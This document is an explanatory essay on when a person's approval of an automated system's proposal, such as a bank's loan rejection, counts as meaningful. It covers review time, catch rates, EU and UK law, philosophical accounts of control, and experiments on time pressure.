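# How much review time makes human approval of automated decisions meaningful

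## What it means for a person to approve an automated decision

Many automated systems propose an action and let a person make the final decision. Banks use them for loans, insurers for claims, and armed forces for missile defence. Programmers use software agents that ask permission before running a command. Approval works as a safeguard only if the person can tell a wrong proposal from a right one, and they often have a few seconds to do so. Whether more time would help is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to understand without a few terms, which an ordinary bank case can introduce.

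A customer applies for a loan of €15,000. The bank's software combines a credit bureau's score with the customer's income and existing debts, and proposes to reject the application because the customer's income fell by half in March. A note from the customer's employer, further down the file, explains that the customer is on parental leave and returns to full salary in September. A clerk opens the case, sees the name, the score, the proposed rejection marked in red and a one-line reason, and clicks "confirm" without scrolling down to the note. The bank sends the rejection letter that evening.

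The clerk is invented, but the set-up is close to real practice. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study from a Berlin internet research institute, describes German banks that feed bureau scores into a traffic-light model. Green applications get a loan, red ones are rejected, and only yellow ones go to a risk analyst, so a red case may have no human approver. The parental-leave detail echoes one of the institute's interviews, in which an adviser had assumed that parents on leave could not get a mortgage until a caseworker suggested handling the application manually. Other lenders assign a person to every case. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender where an AI model recommends approval or denial, and a loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision.

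An approval is a person's decision to let an automated system's proposed action go ahead. The clerk's click was an approval, but probably a nominal one, meaning that the clerk would have given it whatever the case contained. It is hard to tell from a single approval whether it was nominal, because a careful clerk and a careless one leave the same record when the proposal is correct. An approval can also be nominal for only part of a file. This clerk might well stop a rejection that carried the wrong customer's name, yet approve every one whose flaw appears below the first screen.

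The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the system's decisions, as against a formality or a gesture. It also borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but in practice follows the machine. (Courts and regulators have their own tests for when a human decision counts.)

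### Consent and veto

The clerk works under a consent rule, which means nothing happens unless she approves. If she goes to lunch, the application waits. The bank could instead adopt a veto rule, under which the action happens unless she stops it in time. For example, the software could list the day's rejections at noon and send the letters at five. Any rejection she hadn't opened by then would go out anyway. Her silence would count as approval, and nobody could tell from the record whether she had looked.

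*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for the use of AI in software security, makes much the same distinction between a person who approves each action and a person who supervises a machine acting within limits fixed in advance. It attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion over which of these roles people mean. When reviewers are short of time, a consent rule leads to a backlog or quicker approvals, while a veto rule lets actions proceed without review. The two rules produce the same results if a clerk approves everything under the first and never uses her veto under the second.

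### Time used, time available and time needed

Time used is how long the reviewer actually spends on one case, which for the clerk might be eight seconds. Time available is the longest she could spend before a deadline, quota or threat ends the review. Time needed is how long it takes to obtain and weigh the evidence that could change the decision. In the parental-leave case, the clerk would have to find the employer's note, read it and recalculate the income, which might take six minutes.

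On a quiet day with four cases to review, a clerk has nearly two hours for each but spends only eight seconds, so a later deadline would make no difference. On the last day of the quarter, she has 300 cases and 480 minutes, which leaves 96 seconds per case. She uses all of that time, but a parental-leave case needs six minutes, so the quota prevents her from reviewing it properly. Another application gives the customer's year of birth as 2091. Eight seconds is enough for this case because anyone can spot the error in three.

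A conscientious colleague spends twenty minutes on a file that lacks the employer's note because nobody scanned it. Everything on the colleague's screen comes from the software that produced the proposal, so the colleague has no independent evidence, meaning information about the case from outside the system under review. The colleague now also needs time to telephone the employer, and no amount of time is enough if the bank forbids such calls.

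The time a reviewer needs also depends on what they have to judge. The EDPS gives the example of a photograph of a person driving. Confirming that it shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence.

Nuclear safety engineers have had to quantify the gap between time available and time needed. A safety analysis published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calculated the time available by working back from the latest moment an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria. The NRC's 2007 guidance on what plant staff may do by hand during a fire also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A demonstration that a crew can finish in the available time shows that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate, and the guidance calls for enough extra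 time for people to recover from an initial mistake.

If the bank arrived at six minutes by timing its best clerk on a good morning, the figure would be feasible, but a clerk who opened the wrong attachment first would run out of time. The analogy is limited because a plant's crew follows procedures that specify what to do and when, whereas a reviewer must first discover that something is wrong.

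In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for real review across a whole office as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If all 300 cases at the end of the quarter needed six minutes each, the clerk would need 1,800 minutes but have only 480, about 27% of the time a full review takes. Some cases would go unread, or each would get a less thorough reading. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since on the quiet Tuesday the clerk has more than enough time and still clicks after eight seconds.

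When a decision must be made in less time than a competent review takes, hiring more reviewers does not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that human approval of each action is then ruled out, and that the remaining options are to let a machine act within preset limits, subject to veto, or not to automate the decision.

### Counting what a review catches

Three quantities describe how well a review works. The error rate of the system is the share of all its proposals that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those wrong proposals that reviewers stop. A false refusal is a correct proposal that a reviewer wrongly stops. (The "refusal" is the reviewer's, of the proposal. When the proposal is to reject a loan, a false refusal lets through a loan that the bank should have turned down.)

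In a made-up example, the bank's software proposes 1,000 rejections, 5% of which are wrong. The clerks catch 60% of the wrong rejections and mistakenly stop 4% of the correct ones.

| | Proposal is wrong | Proposal is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk stops it** | 30 (errors caught) | 38 (false refusals) | 68 |
| **Clerk approves it** | 20 (errors missed) | 912 (correct approvals) | 932 |
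| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Without the clerks, 50 customers would have been wrongly rejected. With them, 20 are, but the bank also makes 38 loans it should have refused, so the total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 58. Leaving aside the clerks' wages, the review is worth having only if a wrong rejection does more than about 1.3 times the harm of such a loan (38 divided by 30). Correct proposals far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small tendency to stop correct ones adds many mistakes.

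Psychologists use this table in signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the theory to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). In the theory's terms, the 30 are hits, the 20 are misses and the 38 are false alarms. The 912 are, confusingly, "correct rejections", because the reviewer rightly rejected the idea that something was wrong.

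The catch rate and the false refusals have to be considered together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. An overseer with those rates would stop nearly all of the 50 errors in the bank's 1,000 cases, but also 551 of the 950 correct proposals. An overseer that tends to reject proposals will catch some errors by chance, so the study also records whether a rejection names the criterion that the proposal violated.

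Agreement rates are easier to collect than catch rates but much less informative. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but the agreement rate alone can't establish that. If 50 of a system's 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 50 agrees 95% of the time and has a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random also agrees 95% of the time, but would catch only two or three errors on average, a catch rate of 5%.

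Frequent disagreement with a system doesn't prove that people are scrutinizing its recommendations either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a fair system and some from a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. Although they often departed from the advice, their approval protected against bias no better than a nominal approval would have.

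The loan officers in the study by Chen and colleagues went against the AI even more. The AI model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that they approved. The officers' decisions earned more profit than the AI's recommendations would have in 52% of cases, but slightly less on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The sample leaves out applications that the officers rejected, and most of the difference in profit came from the size of the loans. Even so, officers who spent half an hour with each applicant and often overruled the AI added nothing, on average, to the profit on the loans in the sample.

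A bank cannot look up its catch rate, because ordinary records show the 30 errors that clerks caught but not the 20 they missed. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors can grow with volume without anyone noticing. A bank can measure its catch rate by placing known wrong cases, called seeded errors, among real ones. A cruder check, which needs no seeding, is whether a reviewer ever overrides the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.

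### Why answering a clinical alert is different

A hospital drug alert resembles the clerk's screen, except that the software reviews the person's decision. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks the prescription against the patient's record and displays a warning, for instance about an interaction with another medicine. The doctor then changes the order or carries on.

"Override" therefore has opposite meanings in the two settings. A clerk who overrides the software rejects the machine's decision, while a doctor who overrides an alert sticks to her own. A high override rate for alerts means that they seldom change what doctors already meant to do, which depends on how much attention doctors pay to alerts and how many alerts deserve it. The rate can't be used to calculate how often people approve a machine's wrong decisions. The source of the error also differs, since the software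 made the 50 errors in the table, whereas a drug alert is meant to catch the doctor's own error.

Not all automated output in a hospital is an alert in this sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. Like the clerk, the radiologist is reviewing a machine's proposal. A permission prompt from a software agent may look like a warning box, but it is a request for approval.

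Haste has opposite effects in the two roles, since a doctor who clicks through an alert disregards the system and a clerk who clicks "confirm" follows it. The clerk's failing may be automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking other evidence. If that is why she looks no further than the red mark, giving her more time for each case may not change what she does.

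Longer reviews also add to the clerks' work. Suppose the bank gives every case five more minutes and the catch rate in the table rises from 60% to 80%. The clerks then spend 83 more hours on the 1,000 cases and stop ten more wrong rejections, which is roughly eight hours for each one. If only five of the 1,000 proposals had been wrong, the same 83 hours would have stopped just one more. This example assumes the rise from 60% to 80%, so it doesn't show when more time raises the catch rate or by how much.

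## What law and philosophy require before an approval counts

Even if the clerk's eight-second click catches no errors, it can change the bank's legal position. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the article doesn't apply. Banks therefore have a reason to have a clerk approve every rejection, and regulators and courts have had to decide when the clerk's involvement is real.

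### What the legal tests look for

The basic test comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's national data protection regulators wrote together. A company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. Routinely applying a machine's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The regulators also expect companies to record how much people take part and at what stage.

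The parental-leave rejection fails this test. The clerk had the authority, and probably the competence, to stop it, but she never saw the employer's note, which is relevant data. Her eight-second review is evidence that she didn't consider the note. Keeping the file open for an hour without reading the note would also have failed the test.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told OQ her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with low scores in almost all cases. On a narrower reading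 of the law, the bureau could have avoided Article 22 by calling its score a preparatory step, and the bank generally could not have explained the score because it lacked the information behind it.

The judges in the SCHUFA case did not need to ask how long anyone at the bank had looked at the file. Their reasoning relies on something close to an agreement rate, which can't show whether anyone checked the scores. But the secrecy of SCHUFA's method matters more for review, because a bank employee who receives only a number cannot check how SCHUFA arrived at it, however long they spend.

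The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. In the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may also specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, and this power looks broad enough to let them set a minimum review time. The UK rules are looser than the EU's in one respect, because outside certain cases, chiefly those involving sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, a company may let software decide alone if it informs people and lets them contest the decision. The company therefore has less to gain from falsely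 claiming that a person reviewed it.

Employers seem to misjudge how automated their own hiring is. *Meaningful human involvement* reports what the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found when it examined automated recruitment. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers viewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all but concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. It accepts as meaningful the involvement of a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers and can also consult their CVs.

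This test applies to each decision, so an average review time can look adequate even when some decisions fail. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of the 20 candidates the software marked green and three seconds on each of the 80 it marked red. The average is about two minutes per candidate, but any candidate the software wrongly marked red gets only three seconds.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not address whether a given decision is valid. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output. Being aware of a bias is a weaker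 requirement than resisting it, and the article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the rule as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*.

None of this binds the bank yet, because a regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the change. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment. The rules for AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

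None of these texts sets a review time in seconds or minutes. Weapons, moderation appeals and health insurance have their own rules. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) wrote in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. AP finalised its guidelines later that year, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The draft tells companies to look at how many cases each assessor handles in a day and whether there is a daily minimum. It also claims that the less time an assessor has, the less meaningful the intervention, which is too simple as a general rule. In one of AP's own examples, an algorithm flags an unusually high amount as possible fraud, and a person quickly recognises a misplaced comma and would gain nothing from another five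 minutes.

### Judging the process or the result

The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the system's decisions, but does not present this as a reading of the law. The regulators' tests instead concern what a reviewer could do and did, so a reviewer can satisfy either standard without satisfying the other. The loan officers at the Chinese lender, with their half-hour interviews, would easily pass the European regulators' test, yet on average they did not improve profit. Profit is only one measure of a good decision, and the applicants may have valued being heard.

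A definition based on results is hard to apply to a single customer's complaint, because an improvement shows up only over many cases. In practice, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore uses four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", which means trying to prevent harm. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, failed on intentions. Staff could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS separately says that employers should give reviewers enough time, but it doesn't specify how much.

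### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account in 2018 to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone who would have done the same thing whatever the reasons against it lacks this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from individuals to whole arrangements of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions.

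The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If the bank's policy is to count a parent's full salary when the date of return is fixed, the software and the clerk together should treat a customer on parental leave differently from one who has lost a job. In the loan example they don't, so tracking fails even though a person approved the decision.

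The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A clerk who doesn't know how a credit score works doesn't meet this requirement, but the head of credit risk might.

Neither condition mentions time or requires anyone to approve individual cases, so a carefully designed system could satisfy both without a reviewer. In recruitment, by contrast, the ICO says that specialists who help configure a scoring model are not involved in the decisions merely because of that work, since they do it long before and cannot alter a particular outcome. The two positions are compatible because people can control a system without taking part in the decision about a given candidate.

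Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. The EDPS reports that the professionals in the European Commission experiment on hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their decisions responded to reasons, but perhaps not the ones an applicant would want a reviewer to put first.

### Four reviewers

The legal tests and the philosophical account suggest five conditions for an approval to count: enough time, independent evidence, competence, authority to refuse, and responsiveness to the case. A reviewer is responsive if she would have decided differently had the case differed in a way that matters. Responsiveness is tracking applied to one person, and an approval without it is nominal. Four imaginary clerks illustrate how the other conditions affect responsiveness.

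Suppose a bank clerk opens a parental-leave file, looks out of the window for ten minutes and clicks "confirm" without reading it. She has the time, competence and authority to review the file, and she could read the employer's note two screens down. Her approval is still nominal because she would have approved any file, even though the bank would count her among its most careful staff if it judged them by review time.

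An expert's three-second approval can be a real check, but only against errors she would notice that quickly. A clerk with twenty years in lending sees a proposed rejection that lists a monthly rent of €95,000 for a one-bedroom flat. She spots the missing decimal point and stops the rejection. The figures in the next file are ordinary, and she approves it just as fast. That approval is a real check against misplaced decimals, since she would have caught one, but not against a missing note from an employer. She differs from a clerk who approves everything unseen in how she would have treated a wrong proposal. Her knowledge of rents is independent evidence, and it shortens the time she needs. AP makes the converse point that an assessor without insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole evaluation.

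Suppose a careful clerk has no power to refuse. She reads the file, telephones the employer and writes a memo explaining why the rejection is wrong, but her screen has only a "confirm" button, so the rejection letter goes out. Her approval is nominal too, because it would be the same whatever she concluded. More time might improve her memo, but it wouldn't change the decision. The EDPS describes how Polish job centres came close to this between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override the category that an algorithm gave a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. AP gives the example of a manager who sees immediately that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but who has never been told how to change anything in the system.

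**A careful clerk who sees only the system's summary.** The software condenses each file into ten lines, and she may spend half an hour on them and refuse if she likes. The summary reads "income fell by half in March" both for customers who lost their jobs and for those on parental leave. If everything else in the ten lines matches too, the two cases look identical to her, and for any such summary *s*:

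P(she stops it | wrong, *s*) = P(she stops it | correct, *s*)

If the reviewer stops one in ten of these rejections, she will on average catch 10% of the wrong ones and wrongly stop 10% of the correct ones, however long she spends on each. She can still catch a contradiction within the summary, or a claim that conflicts with what she knows about the world. She therefore needs independent evidence only for errors that leave no trace in what the system shows her, but she can't tell from the summary how many of those there are.

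| Clerk | Enough time | Independent evidence | Competence | Authority to refuse | Responsive to the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits without reading | Yes | Available, unused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert, three seconds | Yes, for visible errors | Her own knowledge | Yes | Yes | For visible errors |
| May not refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In opinion only |
| Sees only the summary | Yes | Only her own knowledge | Yes | Yes | Only to what the summary shows |

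### Why time is necessary but not sufficient

The role of time follows from a short argument.

1. An approval protects against a kind of error only if the reviewer is more likely to stop a proposal that contains the error than one that doesn't.
2. The reviewer can be more likely to stop it only by obtaining and weighing evidence that distinguishes the two.
3. Obtaining and weighing that evidence takes a certain time, the time needed.
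4. Therefore a reviewer who uses less than the time needed gives no protection against that error.
5. A reviewer can use the time needed, or much more, and still fail to obtain the evidence, understand it or act on it.
6. Therefore enough time does not guarantee protection.

The clerks who wait, may not refuse, or see only a summary illustrate the fifth step. The third step is the easiest to attack because it assumes that the weighing happens during the review, when much of it can happen earlier. The expert did hers over twenty years, and a colleague could have read the employer's note that morning and flagged it at the top of the file. This work still takes time, but a timer on the clerk's screen would not record it because it happens before the review.

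The argument also relies on a sharp threshold for the time a reviewer needs. Real reviewers vary, and the same person may notice the same flaw in two seconds one day and two minutes another. A more realistic assumption is that the chance of catching an error rises with time, at a rate that depends on the error. The argument doesn't provide that rate, so it has to come from experiments.

### Approval as accountability

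So far the purpose of an approval has been to catch errors, but someone could object that it also serves to make a person answerable for the decision. A company director signs the annual accounts without adding up the invoices, but being answerable for them gives the director a reason to hire competent accountants and pay for an audit. By the same logic, the clerk's approval might be worth having even if the clerk caught no errors. The customer gets a named person to complain about, the bank can't blame everything on the software, and whoever signs has a motive to demand better software. The tracing condition gives this objection some support, since it also requires someone to be in a position to answer for the outcome.

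The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offered a reply in 2019 with the idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators were in much the same position as the clerk with the summary. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an emergency at short notice. The EDPS quotes Elish's conclusion that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

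The clerk has less control than the director, who can replace the accountants or delay the signature. She did not choose the software, set the quota of 300 cases or decide what appears on her screen, so making her answerable gives no incentive to the people who could improve these things. It may even lower the catch rate. AP warns that assessors held accountable for incorrect decisions may become reluctant to challenge the algorithm. If the clerk has to answer for a bad loan she approved against the software's advice, but never for a rejection that followed it, she is always safer choosing "confirm".

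Elish's reply allows approvals that serve only accountability, but it limits who can give them. The manager who buys the software and sets the quota could sign for the process without opening a file, provided the signature is recorded as approval of the process only. The clerk's name on a rejection implies that a person considered this customer's case. If nobody did, the customer may lose a later human review as well as an explanation. In the UK, the right to that review applies only if the original decision was solely automated, as the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains, so a nominal approval that passes for a real one deprives the customer of it.

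## How extra time changes the chance of catching an error

People who decide quickly tend to make more mistakes than people who take longer. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it appears even in tasks as simple as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Extra time stops helping once a person has learned everything they can from the evidence. Whether a bank clerk would catch more wrong rejections with an extra minute therefore depends on how much she could still learn from the evidence when she clicks "confirm".

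### How evidence builds up

The usual explanation for the trade-off is that people collect evidence until they have enough to decide. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in work on memory, describes this as a running total. Each fact the clerk reads pushes the total up, towards "this proposal is wrong", or down, towards "this proposal is correct". Each push is partly random, because facts are ambiguous and attention wavers. She decides when the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. After *t* seconds the total is:

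x(t) = x₀ + vt + σW(t)

Here x₀ is her leaning before she reads anything, and *v*, the drift rate, is the average evidence she gains per second. W(t) is random noise, scaled by σ, and its typical size grows with the square root of the time. Evidence grows faster than noise, so the total becomes more reliable the longer she reads, but with diminishing returns. Suppose she starts neutral, has to stop at a deadline, and chooses the side the total is on. If *v* is a tenth of σ, she will be right 69% of the time after 25 seconds, 84% after 100 seconds and 98% after 400. Each of these fourfold increases in time adds about 14 or 15 percentage points.

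The model also explains why more time sometimes makes no difference. The clerk who sees only an uninformative summary has a drift rate of zero, so she accumulates only noise. The clerk who clicks after eight seconds has a "confirm" threshold so close to her starting point that she reaches it almost at once, whatever the deadline.

Psychologists have mostly fitted the model to choices that take a second or two, with all the evidence in view. A clerk has to search for the evidence. She may read for minutes without getting closer to a decision, then find the employer's note and be able to decide at once. The model is therefore a better guide to the general shape of the curve than to how long a review should take.

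### An illustrative catch-rate curve

A simpler formula captures the same diminishing returns in terms a bank could use:

c(t) = c_max(1 − e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)) for t above t₀, and zero before that

The catch rate, c(t), is the share of errors that reviewers catch within *t* seconds. They take t₀ seconds to open the case and get oriented. With unlimited time, they would catch a share c_max of the errors. In every τ seconds, they catch about 63% of the errors that they could still catch, so a larger τ means that they absorb the evidence more slowly.

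Suppose that c_max is 0.9, t₀ is 10 seconds and τ is 60 seconds, and that 50 of the bank's 1,000 proposed rejections are wrong. (These values are invented.)

| Time used per case | Catch rate | Errors caught, out of 50 | Reviewer hours | Hours per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 14% | 7 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| 70 seconds | 57% | 28 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| 190 seconds | 86% | 43 | 52.8 | 2.3 |

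On this curve, a clerk who spends eight seconds on a file catches no errors, because she clicks before she has found her place in it. Increasing review time from 20 to 70 seconds per file catches about 21 more errors and takes 14 more hours of work. Increasing it further to 190 seconds catches only 14 more and takes another 33 hours.

Very short reviews are also inefficient, because opening the file takes up half of a 20-second review. With these values, clerks catch the most errors per hour when they spend about 42 seconds on each case. If the bank can spare only 5.6 hours, its clerks would catch about nine errors by spending 42 seconds on each of 476 randomly chosen cases, compared with seven by spending 20 seconds on each of the 1,000. More than half of the cases would then go out unreviewed.

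The bank could also try to reduce τ by making the evidence easier to absorb. Halving τ to 30 seconds would raise the number of errors caught with 70-second reviews from 28 to 39. Without that improvement, the clerks would need 130 seconds per case to catch as many.

A tidier display doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to decide, in limited time, whether simulated trauma patients needed a life-saving intervention such as a blood transfusion. A display that brought the patient's information together did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI support, but adding a recommendation to it did. With only 35 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the display alone.

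### The best review time

Another second of review is worth spending as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. Let *p* be the error rate of the system, *L* the harm done by each missed error and *w* the cost of a second of the reviewer's time. Reviewing one case for *t* seconds then has an expected net benefit of pL·c(t) − wt. This is greatest when the harm prevented by the last second equals its cost:

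(pLc_max/τ) · e^(−(t − t₀)/τ) = w

Solving for *t* gives the best review time:

t* = t₀ + τ ln(pLc_max/(wτ))

If a clerk costs €36 an hour, each second of review costs one cent. With 5% of proposals wrong and €100 of harm per wrong rejection, the best review time is 131 seconds. If the harm is €1,000, the best time is 269 seconds. Making the harm ten times greater adds only 138 seconds because each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before.

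A bank can therefore set a sensible review time without a precise estimate of the harm. An error in τ can matter more. In the €1,000 case, if τ were really 120 seconds, the best time would be 445 seconds instead of 269.

The formula depends only on the product of the error rate and the harm, so errors that are ten times rarer shorten the best review time by the same 138 seconds. Rarity may also affect how well people look, which the formula leaves out. When the product is small enough, it is best not to review at all. With the values above, this happens when a missed error does less than about €23 of harm, because even a 42-second review then costs more than the harm it prevents. The best time is therefore either zero or at least 42 seconds.

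The formula leaves out false refusals, which outnumbered the errors caught in the bank's earlier example. The best review time is longer than the formula gives if extra time helps clerks dismiss groundless suspicions, and shorter if it gives them more opportunity to find fault with correct proposals. The formula also ignores fatigue. A clerk who spends 190 seconds on each of 1,000 cases works for more than a week, and the formula assumes that she reads the last file as well as the first. If half the clerks don't read the files at all, the ceiling for the whole office falls from 90% to 45%, and a longer review won't raise it.

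### Experiments that vary the time

An experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) comes closest to measuring how the catch rate changes with review time. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI model's prediction. They first practised on 15 students and learned the correct answers. In the test, the researchers reversed eight correct AI predictions, choosing cases where participants should have known enough to disagree. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds.

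The increase is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28 predictions that the researchers hadn't altered, however long they had. The AI's stated accuracy in the test implies that about seven of those 28 were also wrong. Even if every disagreement had been about one of those seven, participants would have caught no more than about 40% of them. So extra time helped participants catch errors they had the knowledge to spot, but made no visible difference to the rest.

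In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) had 316 people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw a countdown that recommended a minute per alien, though they could overrun it. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. When its advice appeared at the start, the countdown cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, and the catch rate, meaning the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants didn't follow, fell from 59% to 41%.

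The illustrative curve gives 60% at 76 seconds and 36% at 41 seconds. The match is close but coincidental, because the curve uses invented values for a different task.

The participants' average score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, because the AI was right most of the time and people who hurriedly copied it still did well. Among participants without AI advice, the timers cut the score from 0.66 to 0.51. An organisation that monitored only the accuracy of final decisions could halve its review times and see little harm, even though its reviewers were letting through many more of the system's errors.

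In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who started without timers worked more slowly at first. After a timed block, they kept working fast even without timers. Clerks may likewise keep their old pace after a bank lifts a quota, although a 20-minute experiment can't show how long the habit would last.

In both of these tasks, all the information was already on the screen, whereas the clerk has to search for an employer's note. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) describes a task more like the clerk's. In it, 109 clinicians and final-year medical students answered 16 clinical questions from memory, then answered them again using a search engine for medical papers, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. They got 34%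 right from memory, about what guessing would achieve. After searching, they got 41% right under high time pressure and 65% under low time pressure.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because "high" and "low" refer to how participants rated the time they had for each question, not to the limits the researchers assigned at random. A hard question could both make someone feel rushed and lead them to the wrong answer. The high-pressure group also got fewer answers right from memory, 31% against 36% in the low-pressure group. It is fairer to compare the improvement from searching, which was 10 percentage points under high pressure and 29 under low pressure, but this doesn't remove the problem of hard questions. Participants who felt rushed also more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one after searching.

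Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form their own answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing an AI's suggestion. Participants with longer to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, so more time doesn't always make people more independent of it. The effect of having longer to form their own answer depended on the task.

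Mastrianni and colleagues point out that this result can be reconciled with the student experiment, where longer reviews led to more disagreement with wrong predictions, if people in a hurry stay with whichever answer came first. The students saw the AI's answer first, while the people in Cao's experiment gave their own answer first. If a clerk sees the software's proposal as soon as she opens the file, any change she makes with extra time should be away from that proposal. If the bank asked her to decide before seeing the proposal, extra time might bring her decision closer to it, which would help only when the software was right.

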